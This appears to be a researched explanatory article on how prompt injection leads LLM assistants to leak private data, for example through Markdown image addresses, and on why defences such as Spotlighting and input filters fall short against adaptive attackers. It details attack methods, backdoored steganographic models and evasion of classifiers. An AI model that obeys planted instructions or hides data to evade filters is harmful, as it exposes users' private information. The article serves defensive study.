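# How generated text leaks data from systems built on language models, and why filtering the input is not enough

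## How text enters and leaves a system built on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. It has no inbox, browser or passwords of its own, but companies now build LLMs into other software, such as mail assistants that sort and answer a person's email and coding agents that edit files and run commands. In such an LLM-integrated system, the model takes in text from strangers, can reach private data, and generates text that browsers, programs or other models act on. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can exploit this arrangement to move private data to someone with no right to it, which they call exfiltration. Screening the incoming text has not been enough to prevent it.

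### From an email to a web request

In an invented example, Anna works for a building firm and uses a mail assistant in her browser. The assistant can search her mailbox and open web pages. She asks it to summarize her unread mail.

The software gives the model one long text, called the context, which combines standing instructions from the company that built the assistant, Anna's request and the unread emails themselves. The model then generates a reply. If the reply is a tool call, such as a request to open a page that a supplier linked to, the software opens the page, adds its text to the context and runs the model again. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for agents in general. If the reply is an answer for Anna, the software passes it to her browser, which renders it, turning it into a page with headings,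 links and pictures.

Anna wrote one sentence of this text. Most of the rest came from suppliers, newsletters and strangers, and anyone who knows her address can add to it.

### One stream of tokens

The software cuts the whole context, including the instructions, the request and the emails, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers put markers between the parts, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes the context as a single sequence, with no barrier that gives one part more authority than another, so text from a stranger can imitate text from the developer.

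Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection. If a website carelessly combines its own database commands with whatever a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type commands and get the database to run them. The fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the commands so that the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish between data and instructions internally. David C prefers to compare them to a "confused deputy", a program with wide privileges that a less privileged outsider tricks into using those privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models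 "inherently confusable", so the people who build on them can only make the trick less likely and less damaging. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises against using a model.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, researchers mostly had in mind a user who types hostile text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user. They used the name "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone who never uses the system plants instructions in content that the model will later read. The attacker can put the instructions on a web page that a search may later retrieve, or email them directly to the victim. The text can be invisible to a human reader and still reach the model, as the researchers found with the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser.

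Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own, but did not measure success rates. Their paper already described an assistant like Anna's, which reads a message containing instructions, has access to personal data and can send mail. It also raised the possibility of a worm, in which the assistant forwards the hostile message to the next inbox. The paper called input filters "likely brittle" and pointed out that an attacker can encode the instructions to get past them.

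### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together let a system leak private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Anna's assistant meets all three because it can search her mailbox, strangers can write to that mailbox, and it can open web pages. Removing any one of these would prevent the theft, at least in principle, but people want the assistant for exactly these abilities.

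The combination can also arise without anyone designing it. Many users now connect tools from different makers to one model, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A tool that reads mail and a tool that fetches web pages may each be reasonable alone, but neither maker can protect a user who connects both. A single tool can also create the combination. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, which could read private code, publish proposed changes, and read public bug reports that anyone can file.

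The trifecta applies only to data theft, and other kinds of harm are possible without all of its conditions. For example, if an assistant has permission to delete files, hostile text alone can be enough to make it delete them.

### How displaying an answer sends data

"External communication" suggests an assistant that sends an email. A picture will do just as well, and designers have overlooked it repeatedly.

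Chat software usually has the model write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. In Markdown, a picture is a web address with a few symbols around it. When the browser displays the answer, it automatically requests the picture from that address. The request includes the whole address, which whoever runs the receiving server can record. Suppose a hostile email leads the model to generate a picture address that contains a contract price from Anna's mailbox. The browser sends the price to the server when it requests the picture, even if no picture comes back, and Anna may not notice anything. An ordinary link can carry the same information, but Anna would have to click on it.

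Willison (2024) states in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that any chat interface that handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images can leak the private data. GitHub fixed this flaw in Copilot Chat by disabling images from untrusted domains. ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q had all had the same flaw before. A year later, Willison's list of affected products had grown to well over a dozen, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system. The models still followed planted instructions but could no longer send the data out.

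GitHub's repair is in effect an allow-list, a list of the only addresses or actions that a system permits. An allow-list blocks every address that isn't on it, including those nobody thought of. A deny-list names what is forbidden, so its author has to think of every bad address in advance.

Browsers can enforce such a list themselves through a content security policy, which a website sends along with its page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the web standard, defines it as a mechanism for controlling what a page can fetch or execute. In the example on MDN's *CSP* page, the policy allows images from one named site, and the browser refuses to load images from any other. The policy is commonly used to limit the damage when an attacker injects malicious code into a page, as web.dev's *Content security policy* describes. It also suits generated text, because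 the browser applies the list to every image on the page, whether a person or a model wrote the address.

A policy blocks only requests to hosts that its list doesn't allow. CentralCSP, a company that sells tools for managing these policies, warns that a wildcard in the image rule lets any host receive a request and so leaves a covert channel for data. The image rule also doesn't block a link that Anna clicks. The policy applies only in her browser, so if the assistant opens web pages from its maker's servers, the maker has to restrict those requests there.

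### Where a leak can start

In Anna's case, the leak starts with hostile text in the context. Leaks can also start elsewhere, and then the incoming text may contain little or nothing for a check to catch.

Another origin is software that uses the model's output without checking it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls this improper output handling. Bugcrowd, a security company, describes it as passing output downstream without validation, which can, among other consequences, let an attacker's code run. For example, the assistant's maker might let another program run any command that appears in a reply. The command might come from a hostile email, an odd request from Anna, or a mistake by the model, but the fault is in the program that runs it without checking it. This fault and hostile text often occur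 in the same incident, because a planted instruction does the most damage where nothing checks the result.

The last possible origin is the model itself. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who can alter them before a company installs the model can make it serve a hidden purpose, even if every email in Anna's inbox is innocent. Researchers have built such a model, TrojanStego, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. The attacker must also get the altered model to the victim. Planting an instruction is far easier because it takes less skill and money, as Greshake and colleagues noted when they compared the two, and almost no control over the model. OWASP's 2026 list of risks has separate entries for prompt injection, improper output handling, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning, according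 to SC Media.

### Where a defence can stand

Defenders can act at the input, in the model, at the output or on the network. At the input, a filter may detect that the stranger's email is hostile and drop it, or the software can mark or encode untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. In the model, defenders can use training to make it prioritise the developer's and the user's instructions. At the output, software checks the reply before the browser displays it or a tool acts on it, and might remove the picture. On the network, a rule blocks the request because its destination is not on the list, whatever the text contained.

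Defences at the input and in the model reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks because, he writes, 95% is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends fifty emails has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better. David C therefore wants designers to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model and apply a fixed rule to what the system may do. One such rule is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, once Anna's assistant had read a stranger's email, it could do only what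 the stranger is allowed to do.

Fixed rules also make an assistant less useful. One that may open only listed sites, for example, cannot look up a new supplier. Wang and colleagues classify defences a little differently, by whether they act on the text, the model or the execution of actions. They tested eight defences, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Execution-level defences could set strict limits on actions, but they often cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that they disrupted complex tasks. Text-level defences were cheap to run but gave no robust protection against more sophisticated attacks.

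The same review found that most benchmarks for defences use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. This bias makes any defence that simply ignores instructions in documents look better than it is. Real requests often leave the details to a document. Anna might say, "Do what the site manager asks in his last email." The email is untrusted text, but it is also the legitimate source of the instructions, and marking text as data or instructions will not settle which of its sentences the assistant should follow.

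### Attacks outside research

By 2026, attempts were easy to find, but confirmed thefts were not. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, and published the results in April 2026. A pattern search picked out candidate pages, Google's Gemini model classified their intent, and people reviewed the rest. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI search, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, and an attack on Anna would come through private email.

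Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents the threat as more serious. It describes live malicious sites containing planted instructions, some of which were meant to extract sensitive information. It also describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a deployed ad-checking system.

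OWASP still put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list, though it conceded that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP says few attacks reach the public record because security teams work hard to hold them off. That may be right, but the count would be about as low if most attackers had not yet made a serious effort, which is closer to what Google saw.

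Planted instructions can come from a legitimate supplier. In early December 2026 a developer found that the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's public IP address and the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The article found no sign that any agent had complied. The developer had checked that the server's certificate was valid, so a filter that accepted all text from known suppliers would have let these messages in.

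## Encoding untrusted text before the model reads it: Spotlighting

An input filter has to decide which of Anna's emails are hostile. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) proposes a defence that avoids this decision by treating all outside text alike. Every email, web page or document is altered in appearance before it enters the context. The standing instructions describe the change to the model and tell it never to obey text altered this way.

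### Three forms of marking

Suppose a supplier writes to Anna about a delivery. The assistant's software could pass the sentence on in any of three forms.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `The crane arrives on Monday.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The crane arrives on Monday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^crane^arrives^on^Monday.` |
| Encoding (Base64) | `VGhlIGNyYW5lIGFycml2ZXMgb24gTW9uZGF5Lg==` |

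Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. Datamarking replaces every space in that text with a symbol. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as Base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters. Anyone can reverse Base64, so it keeps nothing secret, and capable models can read it without special training.

All three forms try to show the model where each piece of text came from, which a single stream of tokens doesn't do. Delimiters mark where the outside text starts and stops, but a sentence in the middle of a long email still looks like any other sentence. Datamarking repeats the signal at every word. Base64 goes further, because the encoded email doesn't resemble an instruction until the model decodes it. Hines and colleagues suspect that marking pushes outside text into a different region of the model's internal representations, though they admit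 they don't clearly understand why it helps.

They also considered an attacker who knows the scheme. Delimiters fail easily, because the attacker can type the closing symbol and carry on as if the outside text had ended. Datamarking fails on text without spaces if the marks are placed only at spaces. They therefore advise placing the marks at random points and picking a new marker for every call to the model. An attacker has one chance in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> of guessing a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*. With 30 characters and a marker five characters long, that is about one in 24 million.

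The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knew that the assistant used ROT13 could send text already encoded that way, and the software would turn it back into plain English. The researchers preferred Base64 because they believed an attacker could not control its output.

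### The original experiments

The 2024 tests used three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The team generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword, and had the models summarize the documents or answer questions about them. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword did not count.

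With no defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the planted instruction in roughly 50 to 60% of the documents it summarized. Warning it about such instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and Base64 encoding cut it to zero. On question answering, the same model still followed the instruction in 8.0% of cases with datamarking and 1.8% with Base64. With datamarking, the rate was 1.0% for GPT-4 on question answering and zero for text-davinci-003 on both tasks.

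Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. With Base64, the model made decoding mistakes, sometimes invented content, and lost much of its accuracy, while GPT-4 performed well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended Base64 only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest, and advised against delimiting altogether.

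The lowest attack success rates are harder to interpret because they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which read Base64 badly. A model that misreads an email will also miss some of the instructions in it, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from failing to understand the text.

### Mixture of Encodings

GPT-4 also had trouble with Base64, on tasks that the first tests had left out. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that Base64 did not lower GPT-4's score on SQuAD, a reading test that the Microsoft team had also used. But GPT-4's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, fell from 83.0 to 44.6. The newer GPT-4o fell from 53.1 to 5.2 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and from 49.6 to 14.1 on translating English into German.

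The researchers addressed this by asking the model the same question three times, with the outside text in plain form, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher, which here shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. If the answer is a choice between fixed labels, the software adds up each label's probabilities from the three runs and picks the one with the highest total. For example, suppose there are two labels, and a planted instruction makes the model give the wrong one a probability of 90% in the plain run. If the model gives the right label 80% in each encoded run, the right label still wins by 1.7 to 1.3. If the answer is free text, the software shows the model all three answers in a fourth call and asks for a final version.

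The team measured safety with 50 types of attack from an existing benchmark, and usefulness with nine language tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, in which lower is better for attacks and higher is better for the two tests:

| Defence | Attacks via email (%) | Attacks via tables (%) | Attacks via texts to summarize (%) | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 79.9 | 53.1 |
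| Base64 alone | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 64.9 | 5.2 |
| Mixture | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75.5 | 52.0 |

The mixture recovered nearly all of the lost performance in mathematics and most of it in other tasks. The safety result was less clear-cut on GPT-4, where the Caesar cipher alone stopped more attacks than the mixture on three of the four datasets but left the model close to useless for mathematics and translation.

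By the team's measure, which counts each generated token as four input tokens, the mixture used 3.46 times as much computation as an undefended model, compared with 1.31 times for Base64 alone. The first three calls can run in parallel, so Anna's wait would increase less than her employer's bill.

### Attackers who know the defence

Both sets of results come from attack texts that nobody had tuned against the defence. Real attackers can choose their method after learning what the defender has installed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much this matters. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with the method they expected to work best. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out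 of a model.

Three of the methods were automatic and repeated the same loop: propose an attack text, try it on the defended model, score the result, and use the score to propose a better one. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers did not try to limit the resources used in the attacks, because they wanted to know whether a defence holds at all.

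Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The defences were built on quite different ideas. Attacks on a model trained to resist planted instructions succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% in its makers' tests. The best of four classifiers that screen incoming text still let through 71% of attacks. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions, failed 76% of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95% against those who did. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed.

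The test of Spotlighting used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. The fixed attack in the table comes with the benchmark. For the adaptive attack, a language model kept rewriting the planted text in response to feedback, for up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
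|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 tries. The contest participants produced another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences of this kind add no robustness, and the results on three of the four models support this. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, though the researchers believe a larger attack budget would have broken that model too.

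A fair objection to this test is that the 99% figure seems to come from delimiting, the form of Spotlighting that its inventors had advised against using. The paper describes Spotlighting as using delimiter tokens, and *RAISED* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, confirms that the version evaluated in AgentDojo is delimiting.

But datamarking did not do much better. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a version that scatters marker tokens throughout the outside text. The simulated attacker tried to make Gemini 2.0 copy a user's passport number into a calendar entry. With no defence, three automatic attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases. Marking reduced the rates to 13%, 18% and 75% for attack texts tuned on the undefended model. When the researchers tuned the attacks with the marking in place, the rates rose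 to 65%, 82% and 82%. Neither this test nor the one on AgentDojo covered Base64, the strongest form of Spotlighting.

### Tests from 2026

Newer comparisons give little reason to think that Spotlighting has become more effective. *SPILLWAY* (November 2026), which presents a competing defence, tested Spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models. On banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time without a defence and 54.9% with Spotlighting. The largest improvement was on workplace-chat tasks with the bigger Qwen3 model, where the attack success rate fell from 72.4% to 58.1%, but the same model did worse on banking tasks with Spotlighting than without it. All three models are small, and GPT-4o-mini is old.

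The strongest current models are better at ignoring crude attacks, whether or not the untrusted text is marked. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five models. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the five, complied with eight. But the attacks were fixed texts. GPT-5 Mini had also resisted every fixed attack on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search then succeeded against it three times out of four.

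A developer also cannot assume that each new model will be safer than the last. On the main measure in the benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026), attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

### Why marking gives no guarantee

Spotlighting cannot match the protection of a parameterised query, because the same model both reads the email and follows instructions. To summarise an encoded email for Anna, the model has to decode and understand the text, including any order it contains. Only a sentence in the model's standing instructions then keeps it from acting on that order, and the model will usually follow that sentence but is not guaranteed to.

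Many of the successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues presented the harmful step as required by the task, such as a check to complete before the user's request could go ahead, rather than telling the model to abandon its task. Marking identifies such a claim as external, but plenty of true and useful information is external too, so the model still has to judge whether the claim is genuine.

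Models that resist planted instructions often do so by discarding text. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted questions in documents that models had to translate, edit or search for names. They recorded whether the model answered the question, treated it as part of the document or left it out. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided answering in 85.2% of cases but kept the text in only 67.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash avoided answering in 63.4% and kept the text in 90.4%. None of the 48 configurations did well on both measures. The study did not test Spotlighting, but the result is directly relevant because Spotlighting also requires a model to process text without following instructions in it. If Anna wants a translation of an email that says "send the drawings by Friday", the assistant should translate that sentence rather than obey it or leave it out.

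Some hostile emails contain no instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences check for instructions, so they miss false statements in the data. Encoding an email in Base64 would not stop a fraudulent bank account number from reaching the user, because the model would decode the number and report it unchanged.

Spotlighting also places no limit on what the model writes. If a marked email still causes the model to put a contract price into a picture address, the browser will request the picture as usual. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested channel separation, a related method of keeping fetched text apart from instructions, against an allow-list of destinations on GPT-4o. The secret leaked in 38.8% of trials with channel separation and in none with the allow-list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*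 (2026), where users attacked a model directly, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on its output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Marking the incoming text also doesn't help if someone has altered the model's weights to leak data.

### One layer among several

Hines and colleagues presented encoding as a partial solution and used the history of the telephone to explain why. Early networks sent control signals and voices down the same line, so engineers gave the signals their own frequencies to keep the two from interfering. That prevented accidents, but hobbyists learned to imitate the control tones and make free long-distance calls. Engineers eventually fixed this by sending the signals over a separate channel. The researchers compared Spotlighting to the separate frequencies and wrote that language models need an equivalent of the separate channel,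 which current designs don't easily allow.

The Gemini researchers also argue for defence in depth, with a model trained to recognise attacks, defences around it and limits on the wider system. Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that classifiers stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they got past several classifiers used together and do not think adding more solves the problem.

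The public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, partly supports the defenders' case. Participants emailed a simulated assistant much like Anna's. At the hardest level, they had to make it find a profit forecast in someone else's email and send the figure out. The organisers used a strong version of Spotlighting, with random delimiters and a random string in place of each space, and told participants how it worked without revealing the exact markers. Of the teams that tried this level against GPT-4o-mini, 52.9% beat Spotlighting alone, but only 16.6% beat it combined with a text classifier, a second language model acting as judge, and a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

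Combining the defences helped, but less than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest. The other three defences, each used alone, failed against 60.0%, 31.8% and 44.0% of teams. If the four had failed independently, about 4% of teams would have beaten them combined, but 16.6% did. The comparison is rough because different teams tried different levels, but a team good enough to beat one defence was probably more likely to beat the next.

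In a second round, with updated defences, no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues had changed several defences at once, so they could not tell how much each change contributed.

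## What input filters can and cannot catch: a proof and a test

Unlike spotlighting, which lets every email through to the model, an input filter scans each email first and blocks the ones it classifies as hostile. Most filters are small language models or simpler text classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard or the injection classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains, a company can add a filter without retraining the model, which helps when somebody finds a new attack on a product already in use. The filter has to be smaller and faster than the model, or it would add too much cost and delay to every message.

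*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) builds a proof on this difference in computing power. It shows that if a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle is secure, then for some models, every filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain hostile prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter's designers may query the model while they train the filter, but that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights.

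### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to lock a message so that nobody could read it before a set time. A bidder in an auction, for example, might want to keep a bid sealed until bidding closes. Encrypting the bid with a short key doesn't work well, because a thousand computers can search for the key a thousand times as fast as one. The puzzle needs a task that can't be divided among computers, so that adding more of them doesn't speed it up.

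Their task is repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then publishes *n*, a starting number and the number of squarings required. After each squaring, the solver divides by *n* and keeps only the remainder. The last remainder unlocks the message. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *n* is 33, and starting from 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

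The maker has a shortcut. Squaring 2 five times is the same as raising it to the power 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Anyone who knows the two primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Here the divisor is 20 and the remainder is 12, so the maker calculates 2<sup>12</sup>, which is 4,096. Dividing that by 33 leaves 4, the same answer the solver gets. This saves nothing with five squarings, but with a trillion, the maker still needs only a short calculation, while the solver has to do every squaring. Real puzzles use primes so large that the solver cannot work them out from *n*.

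Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut of their own, but the assumption has held up so far. In 1999 Ron Rivest announced a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it after three and a half years on an ordinary PC processor, 15 years earlier than expected. A second team, with specialised hardware, was on track to finish in two months. Each squaring took much less time than Rivest predicted, but nobody had found a way to skip any, and the theorem depends on the number of steps rather than the time they take.

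### The argument in steps

The proof hides the puzzle in the randomness of ordinary text. A language model chooses each token partly by chance, so a long string of random digits lies behind everything it generates. Ball and colleagues treat innocent prompts as the output of such a generator, which everyone knows, including the filter. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker locks a hostile instruction in a time-lock puzzle and disguises the result as a string of random digits.
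2. The attacker generates a prompt in the usual way, but with these digits in place of random ones. The prompt reads like any other.
3. The model in the theorem works back from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. The filter can work back to the digits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the digits look random.
5. If some fast filter could still separate the hostile prompts from the innocent ones, it would also be a fast way to tell a locked puzzle from random digits. That would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

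A filter could catch a Base64 message by blocking all text that looks odd, but these hostile prompts contain no odd strings. A filter that blocks them must therefore block innocent prompts at nearly the same rate.

### The conditions

The theorem's most important condition is that the filter has far less computing power than the model. If the model takes *t* steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*<sup>ε</sup> steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps.

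Real filters are smaller than the models they protect. The 2026 conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. But a filter that uses a tenth or a hundredth of the model's compute may still be above the theorem's limit. The theorem gives a reason to expect blind spots in filters that use little compute, but it doesn't establish how large a particular filter would have to be to avoid them.

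The proof also requires that innocent prompts vary enough to have room for a hidden puzzle, and that hostile instructions be rare among all the messages that could be hidden. An innocent prompt will then almost never unlock a hostile instruction by accident, so the model behaves normally for everyone except the attacker, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the hidden behavior.

The puzzle itself must also be secure. A quantum computer could break the 1996 design, but cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles on a different mathematical problem that may resist quantum attacks.

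Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions of the result for a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance because the two share a secret key. In that case, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, as long as the filter cannot break standard encryption. An attacker would first have to get the key into the model, possibly by altering its weights.

### Output filters

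An output filter has more information than an input filter because it receives both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues also allowed it more computing power than the model. They still proved that for every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful replies from the first model's harmless ones. The harmful reply contains a locked puzzle, and the harm appears only after something outside the system unlocks it, which takes far more time than the filter has. The paper compares this to a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude clients with certain characteristics. A reader might not notice the harm until the firm had carried out the plan.

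The proof applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Otherwise, the researchers acknowledge, an output filter is trivial to build. Data theft can be easy or hard to recognise. A short program can check whether a reply contains a picture address that isn't on an allow-list, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But if Anna's assistant may write to suppliers, a contract price could be hidden in the wording of an ordinary message, and the output theorem suggests that a filter might never find it.

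### What the theorem means for real products

The theorem shows that, given any model, somebody could build a malicious version of it. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, caution that it does not show that a given deployed model is already open to attack. For example, Anna's assistant might be unable to recover a puzzle from the wording of an email, and then this particular attack would fail. Quanta Magazine therefore goes too far when it ends its account by extending the result to every filter-based system and to all future technology.

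In 2025 Ball and colleagues conceded that their model may behave in a "contrived" way, but argued that it should still be taken seriously. They pointed out that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The 2026 version adds that a regulator who imposes a filter from outside, without access to the weights, needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample proves that no such filter exists. This is a good argument against a universal filter, but Anna's employer only needs a filter that works for one known model.

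The 2026 paper also concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. The proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover filters nearly as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that text designed for an equally powerful filter might still fool it. They also argue that such a filter would be pointless, since its owner could use it instead of the untrusted model. That objection is weaker in Anna's case. Her employer may trust the model and worry only about the emails, and replacing the model with the filter would expose the filter to the same emails.

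The proof works for any definition of a harmful prompt, so an instruction to send out contract prices could count as one. But the researchers had in mind a prompt that makes up the model's entire input, while Anna's attacker controls only one email in a long context. Emails vary enough that the theorem plausibly extends to this case, though the paper doesn't prove it. Even if it does extend, an email that got past the filter would meet only one of the lethal trifecta's three conditions.

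Text that a filter cannot read is already a practical problem, even without time-lock puzzles. According to the security company Adversa AI's disclosure *Grok chat history leak* (2026), encrypted instructions could make xAI's assistant Grok leak a user's chat history, and the attack still worked on 19 August, about two months after Adversa AI reported it.

### A test with instructions hidden in numbers

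A filter can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of signal. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (Sinha and Chavan, June 2026) tested this on a system that processes files of numerical settings for computer-generated sound and terrain. A trusted program turns each file into a readable report, and a language model summarizes the report or extracts fields from it. The attacker can submit a file but cannot change the program, the model or the user's request.

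The researchers planted false content, such as a failing quality grade, and counted an attack as successful if the model repeated a fake marker from that content. The test measured whether hostile content could get past the filters and into the model's answer. The researchers call this leakage, but no private data left any system. They ran 14,400 attacked trials on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

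The same content appeared as ordinary prose in the file only, in the report only, in both or in neither. When hidden in the file, it was stored as numbers. When hidden in the report, it appeared in a technical listing that broke the sentences into fragments, which the models could still read. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Content appears as prose in | No defence | Warning to the model | Pattern check on the report | Trained classifier |
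|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and report | 92.7 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| File only | 98.3 | 93.9 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Report only | 84.8 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither | 94.0 | 80.6 | 95.0 | 94.3 |

The classifier scanned both the file and the report, so it caught the content whenever either one contained it as prose. When neither did, it caught nothing, and 94.3% of about 900 attacks succeeded. Its highest score on these samples was 0.225, below the 0.5 needed to raise an alarm. A second classifier, built on a small neural language model, missed the same attacks, even with its alarm threshold lowered to 0.05.

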